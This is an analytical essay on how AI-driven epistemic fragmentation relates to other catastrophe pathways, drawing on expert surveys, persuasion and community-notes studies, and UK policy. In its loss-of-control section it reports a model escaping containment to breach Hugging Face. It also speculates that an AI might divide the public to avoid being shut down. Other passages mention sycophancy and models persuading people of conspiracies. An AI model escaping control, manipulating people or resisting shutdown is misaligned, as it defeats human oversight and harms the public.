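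The written results give no separate figure for loss of consensus reality, but they imply a range. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and only five, not including loss of consensus reality, stayed above 10%. The four largest reductions were for other risks, and the smallest of these was about 8 points, so the probability for loss of consensus reality should have fallen by no more than that. Its probability under business as usual should therefore be between 5% and about 18%. That range is too wide to show whether the experts considered loss of consensus reality more or less likely than false information to cause a catastrophe.

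False information was among the five risks with the highest average severity, a measure that also counts harms well short of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that these five "stood out with higher probabilities", but governance failure, at about 14%, and AI that pursues goals of its own, at about 17%, both had a higher probability of catastrophe than false information.

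### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts could rate a risk as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria. These included the deaths and financial losses mentioned at the beginning, and a "global breakdown of truth and trust", with civil wars and an inability to discern facts as examples. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, asked the experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe one.

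The scale already counted epistemic damage as a catastrophe rather than only a risk factor. An expert who expected AI to destroy the world's shared sense of truth had to call that catastrophic, even if she thought the damage would be gone in ten years. The answers therefore can't show that experts independently came to regard epistemic damage as a catastrophe.

The financial threshold created a similar problem. One expert, commenting on false information, treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, presumably by spreading the survey's $100 billion over five years. The expert thought worldwide losses from scams were already far above that. On that reading, ordinary frauds can add up to a catastrophe even if most are too small to make the news. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some risks already cause more damage than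 that every year.

The experts may also have counted different harms. One, writing about loss of consensus reality, included harm from trade wars, the war in Ukraine and disagreements during the COVID-19 pandemic, none of which AI started. Another, commenting on a different risk, asked whether to estimate the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. For fragmentation, these estimates could differ greatly, because people were divided long before chatbots existed.

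In the same comment about trade wars, the expert also described the end of shared reality as a loss of the means of coordination that prevent species-scale catastrophes. That argument treats division as a risk factor, so the expert's probability combined the harm division does directly with the harm it might allow, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

All of these percentages are beliefs, not observed frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warn that AI risk specialists may give higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants in forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey's lower threshold should raise its estimates, but it is hard to know how much of the gap this explains.

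The survey has one clear advantage over a single author's opinion. The experts used the same list and scale for every risk, so some of their biases should affect all 24 risks similarly. Their comparisons between risks are therefore probably more reliable than their percentages, though still uncertain because different people rated different risks.

### Four other pathways

Fragmentation is one of several ways AI might cause a catastrophe without a single obvious accident or attack. The table compares it with four others. The speeds are rough judgements.

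| Pathway | Who or what acts | How fast | End state | Role of fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fragmentation | Often nobody in particular, sometimes propagandists | Years or decades, then a sudden crisis | None of its own, because another danger does the final damage | |
| Power concentration | A small group, a company or a government | Months to decades | Rule that nobody can remove | Cause early on, sometimes an effect later |
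| Racing between developers | Companies and states | Months or years | None of its own, because unsafe systems do the damage | Minor cause, and racing can happen without it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Everyone who replaces people with AI | Years or decades | Humans permanently lose influence and may die out | Makes resistance harder but isn't necessary |
| Loss of control to AI | AI systems with harmful goals | Possibly days, possibly years | AI holds power, and humans may die out | Delays the response, and AI might create it deliberately |

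Neither fragmentation nor racing has an end state. Both make other disasters more likely, so it makes little sense to ask whether either is "worse" than an AI takeover.

### Power concentration

A group that wants to seize power benefits from divided opponents. If half the country believes an election was stolen and the other half believes that claim is a pretext for a coup, the two halves will find it hard to defend the courts together. Fragmentation is therefore a plausible cause of concentrated power when a group is trying to seize it.

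Once the group has won power, it may want everyone to believe the same things. A government that controls the broadcasters, schools and chatbots can give everybody the same account of events, which would be closer to homogenisation than to fragmentation. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside raise this possibility when they warn that AI could centralise control over the information people trust. Surveys might then show high public trust and broad agreement on the facts, and anyone who measured only division would wrongly conclude that public epistemics had improved.

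Some of this uniformity could be feigned. In a dictatorship, people who think the official harvest figures are invented have good reason to keep quiet, so each of them may conclude that no one else has doubts. Their silence keeps them from gaining the common knowledge that open resistance would require.

But a ruler can achieve the same thing by confusing people. If the state floods the country with dozens of contradictory stories about every scandal, its critics will believe different ones and struggle to unite. This takes less effort than persuading everybody, and generative AI reduces the effort further. Permanent rule could therefore come with either uniform belief or deep confusion, depending on which method works better for the ruler.

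In the survey, Saeri and colleagues report an 18% probability of catastrophe from "power centralization" under business as usual and 11% with mitigations. These figures are hard to use for this pathway because the category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert who expected severe inequality could give it a high probability even if she didn't expect a dictatorship.

### Racing between developers

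Competing developers may release systems before testing them properly, and better information would not necessarily stop them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each earn 10 if both test thoroughly. If only one skips the tests, it gets to market first and earns 12, while its rival earns 4. If both skip them, accidents put customers off and each earns 7. Each company therefore earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even if both know they would earn more if both tested.

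Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the other runs them, and 7 instead of 4 if the other skips them. So both skip them and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had run them. This can happen even when both companies understand the problem perfectly and agree on every fact.

Common knowledge would have been enough for the two farmers on the riverbank, but a company gains by being careless even when it is certain its rival will be careful. With a fine of 4 for skipping the tests, a company would earn less by being careless than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (8 instead of 10) or careless (3 instead of 4).

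That would explain why leaders of AI companies can call for a slowdown while their companies carry on. Fragmentation could still matter, because somebody has to impose the fine, and a public that can't agree whether untested systems are dangerous may not elect people who will. The 2026 polls suggest that this disagreement was not the main obstacle in the United States.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study seem to have regarded the risk from racing as fairly easy to reduce. They put the probability of catastrophe from racing at 16.6% under business as usual and about 7% with mitigations, a larger proportional fall than for weapons or dangerous capabilities. But each expert had to imagine what the mitigations would be, and some may have imagined governments agreeing to measures that the race itself makes unlikely.

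### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of competitive pressure to the whole of society. In the scenario it describes, humanity loses its influence because companies, governments and consumers keep finding that a machine does the job better than a person. No AI system has to plot against anyone or suddenly become more capable for this to happen.

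Society serves human interests partly because people steer it deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. It also does so because it depends on their work and spending. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay for labour. Companies pay people because they need their work, and they have to offer what people want because people have that money to spend. A state has similar reasons to look after citizens who pay its taxes.

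If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would speed up the change. Firms that require human oversight become slower than firms that don't. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of more computing power, but a new engineer takes years to train. Employers must pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but they have few comparable obligations for AI. As people begin to expect a skill to be automated, fewer learn it, which makes automation more necessary.

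The economy, culture and the state can normally correct one another. If companies treat people badly, voters can demand new laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection would fail because the companies that profit from replacing people with AI would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

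Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities. They regard the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself and think it could end in extinction.

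Excellent public epistemics might not prevent people from losing control of most of the economy. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year today, all directed by people, and 2,000 units a year in fifty years, of which people direct 200 and AI systems direct 1,800. People would be twice as rich, but the share of output they direct would have fallen from 100% to 10%. Official statistics could report this accurately and everybody could trust them, yet many voters might see no reason to object because their incomes had doubled.

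Even voters who understood the process and did object to it would face the same problem as the two AI companies, because they would still have reasons to take part. Someone who refuses to use an AI lawyer may lose her case, and a country that bans AI managers may lose its industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to such pressure to displace those who resist it.

Fragmentation would make disempowerment even harder to resist, because resistance would require people to agree on a common rule and enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to coordinate. Division would then be both an effect of disempowerment and a cause of more of it. But disempowerment could continue even if public epistemics were repaired, if the competition remained.

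The weakest part of the argument is the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Norway's government gets a large share of its income from oil and gas, which few people are needed to produce, and Norway is still a democracy. Laws and habits can outlast the conditions that created them. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the army, so their government has never been independent of them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has yet seen a society that could do without human labour altogether. This means nobody can test the argument, but the lack of precedent is also a good reason to take it seriously.

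### Loss of control to AI

In the best-known account of AI catastrophe, AI systems pursue harmful goals and people can't stop them. This could happen much faster than the other pathways, and the main failure would be technical. If engineers can't tell whether a system is deceiving them, public trust in the engineers doesn't help.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example of an AI failure that did not depend on what the public believed about AI. In July 2026, according to Axios, an OpenAI model escaped the environment meant to contain it and breached Hugging Face's platform.

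Public beliefs matter more before and after an AI system escapes than during the escape. They affect whether governments require better containment beforehand, and how quickly people accept afterwards that something has gone wrong. If an AI system were disrupting power supplies, and half the population believed that the government had invented the story to justify emergency powers, operators might be slow to shut the affected systems down. Public beliefs matter less in a faster takeover, because even a united public might not find out about one that lasted days, though it would have time to respond to one that lasted years.

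An AI system might also divide people on purpose, as a tactic in a takeover. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts includes deception, persuasion and political strategy. To avoid being switched off, a system could try to convince one political party that its opponents were behind the shutdown attempt. This is speculation, but the persuasion experiments suggest that the system would have some of the necessary skill.

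### Disasters with several causes

These pathways can easily combine, so it is misleading to treat them as competitors. For example, two companies might race to release a powerful model, one of them might skip its tests, a divided public might ignore the early warnings, and the model might end up in control of a country's infrastructure. That single disaster could be counted under racing, fragmentation or loss of control. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate the 24 risks separately. They acknowledge that some categories overlap or interact and that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so adding up the experts' percentages would count some disasters more than once.

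This kind of survey is likely to understate the effect of a risk factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe in a divided society and an 18% chance in a united one. Fragmentation is then responsible for 3 percentage points, but an expert will probably record all 21 under weapons and cyberattacks. If fragmentation adds the same amount to five other dangers, its total effect could be considerable, but none of that effect would appear in its own row of the table.

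The reverse mistake, counting the same disaster twice, is also possible. If a disaster needed both a rushed release and a divided public, preventing either would have avoided it. Someone who studied racing could then truthfully attribute the whole disaster to racing, and someone who studied fragmentation could attribute all of it to fragmentation, so their shares would add up to 200%.

A better survey would collect expert estimates of how much good public epistemics would lower the probability of each catastrophe. The Delphi study did not collect these estimates, and its comparison of two futures does not provide them, because the pragmatic mitigations could include anything from election rules to laboratory security.

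## What could interrupt the pathway

Breaking any one of the four links would interrupt the pathway. Most of the interventions that researchers have tested target the first link, because a person's beliefs are much easier to measure than a government's competence.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used a chatbot to correct false beliefs. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory, explained the evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to the participant's evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

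Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average. It fell about 17 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and about 12 points more in the second. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The effect had not noticeably shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

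In the earlier experiments on AI persuasion, by contrast, most of the effect on political opinions faded. A conspiracy theory may be different because it depends on factual claims. Someone who learns that steel loses its strength long before it melts has a lasting answer to one popular argument about the collapse of the World Trade Center. This explanation is a guess, and the two-month follow-up was also shorter than the five to ten months in the later persuasion study.

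Follow-up experiments have repeated the result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. In *Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared only when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence. These studies confirm the result less strongly than independent replications would, because the same core team ran them.

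The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. People who regard AI companies as part of the conspiracy are less likely to start a conversation with one, and a fragmented society would have more such people.

### The same skill in reverse

An AI that can correct false beliefs can also create them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed the model to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others. A version without safety restrictions was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. The standard version gave very similar results, so OpenAI's restrictions did little to prevent this. Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies more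 favourably than the one that debunked them.

Two other findings are more encouraging. A second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. True beliefs are therefore easier to promote than false ones when the persuader has to be honest. But a propagandist running a model on his own computer can leave out that instruction.

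### Notes that both sides rate as helpful

Crowd-sourced notes are meant to correct false beliefs without giving one persuader so much influence. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Fractured reality* (2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends crowd-sourced knowledge systems, among other remedies.

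In simplified form, X's software predicts each rating like this:

rating = μ + u + n + (f × g)

Here μ is the average rating, u is how generous the rater is, and n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The rater's position on the main line of disagreement is f, and the note's is g. The product of f and g measures how much the rater likes the note because it suits their side. X shows a note if n reaches a threshold, usually about 0.4.

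In an invented example, 80% of raters are on one side (f = 1) and 20% are on the other (f = −1), μ is 0.2, and u is 0 for everybody. The first side rates note A at 0.9 and the other rates it at 0.1, while both rate note B at 0.7. Note A has the higher average, 0.74 against 0.70. But the formula attributes much of note A's popularity to partisanship and gives it an n of only 0.3. Note B gets an n of 0.5, so X shows note B.

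*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, comparing posts that received a visible note with a weighted combination of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11% to 12%, because most sharing took place before the note appeared.

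People on both the left and the right may also accept community notes more readily than official verdicts. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans misleading posts with either a community note or a simple warning flag. Participants across the political spectrum trusted the notes more, apparently because the notes explained what was wrong with the posts.

But the requirement for agreement makes the system weakest where fragmentation is worst. Like the response in the blocking-vote example, a note needs support from both sides. If two groups accept no common evidence about an election, no accurate note will satisfy both, and false posts about it stay uncorrected. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never became visible. Many were probably bad notes or duplicates, so that figure doesn't show how many good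 corrections the system lost.

### Where a recording came from

Provenance labels let people test a file's authenticity in a way that doesn't depend on their opinions. In the most common standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file. It includes in the record a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If somebody alters the file, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.

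An AI system can watermark its output by making tiny changes to the pixels, sound or choice of words, and a detector looks for the pattern. A watermark can survive copying that removes an attached record, but compressing or editing the file can weaken it.

Both methods often fail in practice:

- **Lost labels.** A screenshot discards the attached record, and many platforms remove it when users upload a file. When the *Washington Post* (2025) uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, and it put the notice in the video's description.
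- **Missing labels.** A forger can use software that adds no label, so the absence of one proves nothing.
- **Misleading labels.** A signature shows which device or company signed a file, but not that the scene is what the caption claims. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

A label can also make people doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked 4,976 people in the US and the UK to judge news headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it.

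Labels may be more useful for defending genuine recordings than for catching fakes. A politician would find it harder to dismiss a damning video if the camera had signed it and its provenance record were intact. That would reduce the liar's dividend, but only among people who trust the company that issued the keys. Seger lists provenance among seven areas for action that emerged from the Demos and CETaS crisis scenarios, and reports that the experts found "no silver bullets".

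### Agreement between groups

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that they built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments in Britain had 5,734 participants in total.

In groups of about five, people wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose a statement by treating the predicted rankings as votes, then revised it after the participants criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms and did not simply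 repeat the majority's view.

The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the machine would perform against an experienced mediator. Tessler and colleagues also tested agreement about policy, and the machine did not check facts. Two people might both endorse a statement about vaccine policy while still rejecting each other's evidence about whether vaccines work.

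Scale is another problem for citizens' assemblies, which typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*. In a country with 48 million voters, that is at most one voter in 240,000. AI could make much larger discussions affordable by summarising contributions and moderating them. But Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. A summary that left out those views would make participants appear to agree more than they did.

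Changing what people see takes less of their time. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 presidential election for their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, it moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others', without X's cooperation.

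Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to roughly three years of change in American polarisation. The experiment gives good evidence that the order of a feed affects hostility, but it did not test how long the effect lasts once the feed returns to normal. People who dislike each other less may accept shared evidence more easily, but the experiment did not measure this.

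### What developers track

Developers control how persuasive their models are and the rules for using that ability. Three documents differ in their approach to AI that manipulates people.

| Document | Treatment of manipulation | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | One of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models | The company must evaluate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if not |
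| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A critical capability level for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Reaching the level calls for further assessment and safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No longer a tracked category | OpenAI relies on usage policies and investigations of misuse |

The EU's definition is the broadest of the three. It covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to, but they must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties.

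OpenAI had tracked persuasion since the first version of its framework in 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. The 2025 version tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. Two of these are that the harm be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it be immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public knowledge will usually fail the latter condition unless it is already permanent, so the framework leaves out most of the harm in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

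OpenAI still forbids political campaigning with its models and investigates influence operations. It has also signed the EU code, which requires it to assess manipulation even though its own framework doesn't.

None of these rules fits sycophancy well, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody has no strategy or target population. Developers can still reduce it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. Users had made that problem obvious, but it would be harder for anyone to notice an assistant that selected true facts to suit each user.

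### What large companies acknowledge

The companies that build AI are a small fraction of those that use it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. The 200 companies were the top 100 and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Five risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. The 19 risks outside the top five each received under 2.6% of acknowledgements on average. Loss of consensus reality and false information were both outside the top five, although the experts in the earlier survey had put false information among the five most severe risks.

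Silence in public documents is weak evidence of neglect, because a company may manage a risk without announcing it. Announcing a risk also doesn't show that a company is managing it. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not publicly listed. It is more telling that companies in the roles experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it.

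Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and say what they are doing about each. They cite evidence that listed British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them disclose those emissions. But nobody has a unit for damage to shared knowledge comparable to tonnes of emissions, so companies might respond to a disclosure rule with only general reassurances.

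### Britain's attempt to protect its institutions

In August 2026, Demos published *Epistemic Security: Information resilience priorities for 2026-2029*, which calls for coordinated action across government to secure the country's supply of information, confront unaccountable corporate power and dependence on foreign technology, revive trusted and local news, and update regulation.

Perry (2026), who co-wrote the Demos report, had made more specific proposals a month earlier in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*. The table compares some of them with the nearest steps governments have taken.

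| Proposal | Nearest step so far |
|---|---|
| Put the prime minister in charge of the Defending Democracy Taskforce, with a published strategy | The taskforce has existed since 2022 |
| Plan for information crises as civil emergencies | The government has added democratic interference to its public list of national risks |
| Let Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforce crisis protocols on platforms | Protocols are voluntary |
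| Require platforms to give prominence to public-interest news | The previous government drew up plans |
| Develop a long-term strategy for public digital infrastructure, beyond short-term funding for local news | The previous government began investing in local news |

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the second step. The register helps professionals prepare, but listing a risk doesn't create a response to it.

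Responsibility for the problem has also moved between departments. In 2025, when a member of parliament asked about Demos's first paper on the subject, a minister pointed to the science department's work on information resilience (Parallel Parliament, *Defending Democracy Taskforce*, 2025). After taking office in 2026, Andy Burnham reorganised the government and made the culture department the lead, according to RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*. A single lead department may help, but staff who have just changed departments could respond more slowly if a crisis came soon.

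In September, Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence. Its job is to detect, attribute and disrupt information attacks by hostile states, according to The Wayfinder's *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*.

Britain has begun parts of this programme. So far this has produced new bodies, plans and funding, but no measured improvement in how the country handles a crisis. Perry considers the previous government's efforts too small for the problem. If she is right, their results would be weak evidence of what a larger programme could do.

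### Who decides what is true

Measures like these give somebody more influence over what the public believes, and critics fear that a government would use that influence to suppress dissent. Big Brother Watch's *response to Government announcing a National Centre for Information Defence* accepts that Britain should act against hostile states, but warns that earlier units strayed into domestic politics. The campaign group has found that these units recorded and flagged lawful criticism of the government by MPs, journalists and members of the public, and led to the removal of some lawful speech. It wants parliament's intelligence committee to oversee such work.

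An honest authority can also be wrong. A better public authority makes fewer mistakes, but it still needs critics to find the ones it makes. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated as a "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus could spread through the air. If platforms had removed every post that contradicted the organisation, they would have removed correct warnings. In the town with lead in its water, an official who silenced the second laboratory would have protected the first one's mistake.

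The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom, reports that overreacting to false information may be an even greater threat than the information itself. It argues that the measures needed to eliminate false information would end an open society. British law moved in a similar direction in 2022, when the government removed powers from the Online Safety Bill that would have let Ofcom regulate some lawful but harmful content.

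One reply from supporters of a stronger public role is that the government should act only against foreign states. Nina Jankowicz defends the new centre partly on this ground in The Wayfinder, and points out that Burnham emphasised people's resilience rather than removing posts. Jankowicz led a similar American board that the government dissolved in 2022 after critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", so she has experience of the problem and a stake in the argument. Her reply is reasonable, but the boundary between foreign and domestic speech is hard to keep. A foreign campaign often works by repeating what real citizens say, so investigators who follow it will end up reading lawful domestic speech.

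A second reply is to separate advice from enforcement. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, suggests a public institution that would improve understanding of the problem, connect the bodies involved and make recommendations. An institution that cannot remove content is less dangerous if it is captured or mistaken, but it may struggle to get platforms to act in an emergency.

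Some measures avoid an official verdict. Provenance records show where a file came from, and crowd-sourced notes add information to a post without removing it. These measures address the fear of suppression well, but they protect less against shared error, because two hostile groups can both approve a note that is wrong.

If a government does nothing, companies will continue to decide what billions of people see. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment showed that these decisions affect how people feel about their political opponents. This is a good reason for outside scrutiny of platforms, but it doesn't justify letting a government decide instead, because a government also has police and courts.

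The objection is therefore strongest against secret powers to remove lawful speech and much weaker against publishing evidence, funding independent news or prosecuting fraud, where people can see and challenge what the authority is doing.

### Whether institutions work better

The experiments on chatbots, notes, mediation and feeds measured beliefs, sharing, agreement and hostility. None tested whether a public institution detected a problem sooner, made a better decision or carried one out more effectively. Any benefit to institutional capacity depends on the later links of the argument, where the evidence is weaker.

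The best evidence that information can improve what governments do comes from outside the debate about AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. One experiment randomly chose mayors to learn about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Their municipalities were ten percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. This improved institutional decisions, but the policy was cheap and uncontroversial, and nobody was spreading lies about it.

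Local news may help institutions too. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that American local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a newspaper closed, apparently because lenders expected less scrutiny of how officials spent the money. On a debt of $100 million, that is an extra $50,000 to $110,000 a year. The finding supports the proposal to protect local news, but it doesn't show that a subsidy would reverse the damage after a newspaper has closed.

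Researchers have begun to develop better measures of societal resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coping capacity, which helps a society absorb a shock and recover from it, from adaptive capacity, which helps it plan and reduce future risks. The paper uses this distinction to assess Microsoft's public documents about AI agents. Such documents can show that a company offers customers a tool for detecting failures, but not whether the tool helped anyone recover faster.

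A direct test would be possible at a small scale. Demos has been trialling Waves, a model of local democracy that uses AI to involve more people in council decisions, according to its paper *Devolution done wrong risks a democratic black hole*. If councils adopted Waves in a random order, researchers could compare those that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet, measuring how quickly they found problems, how often they had to reverse decisions and how many residents complied with those decisions.
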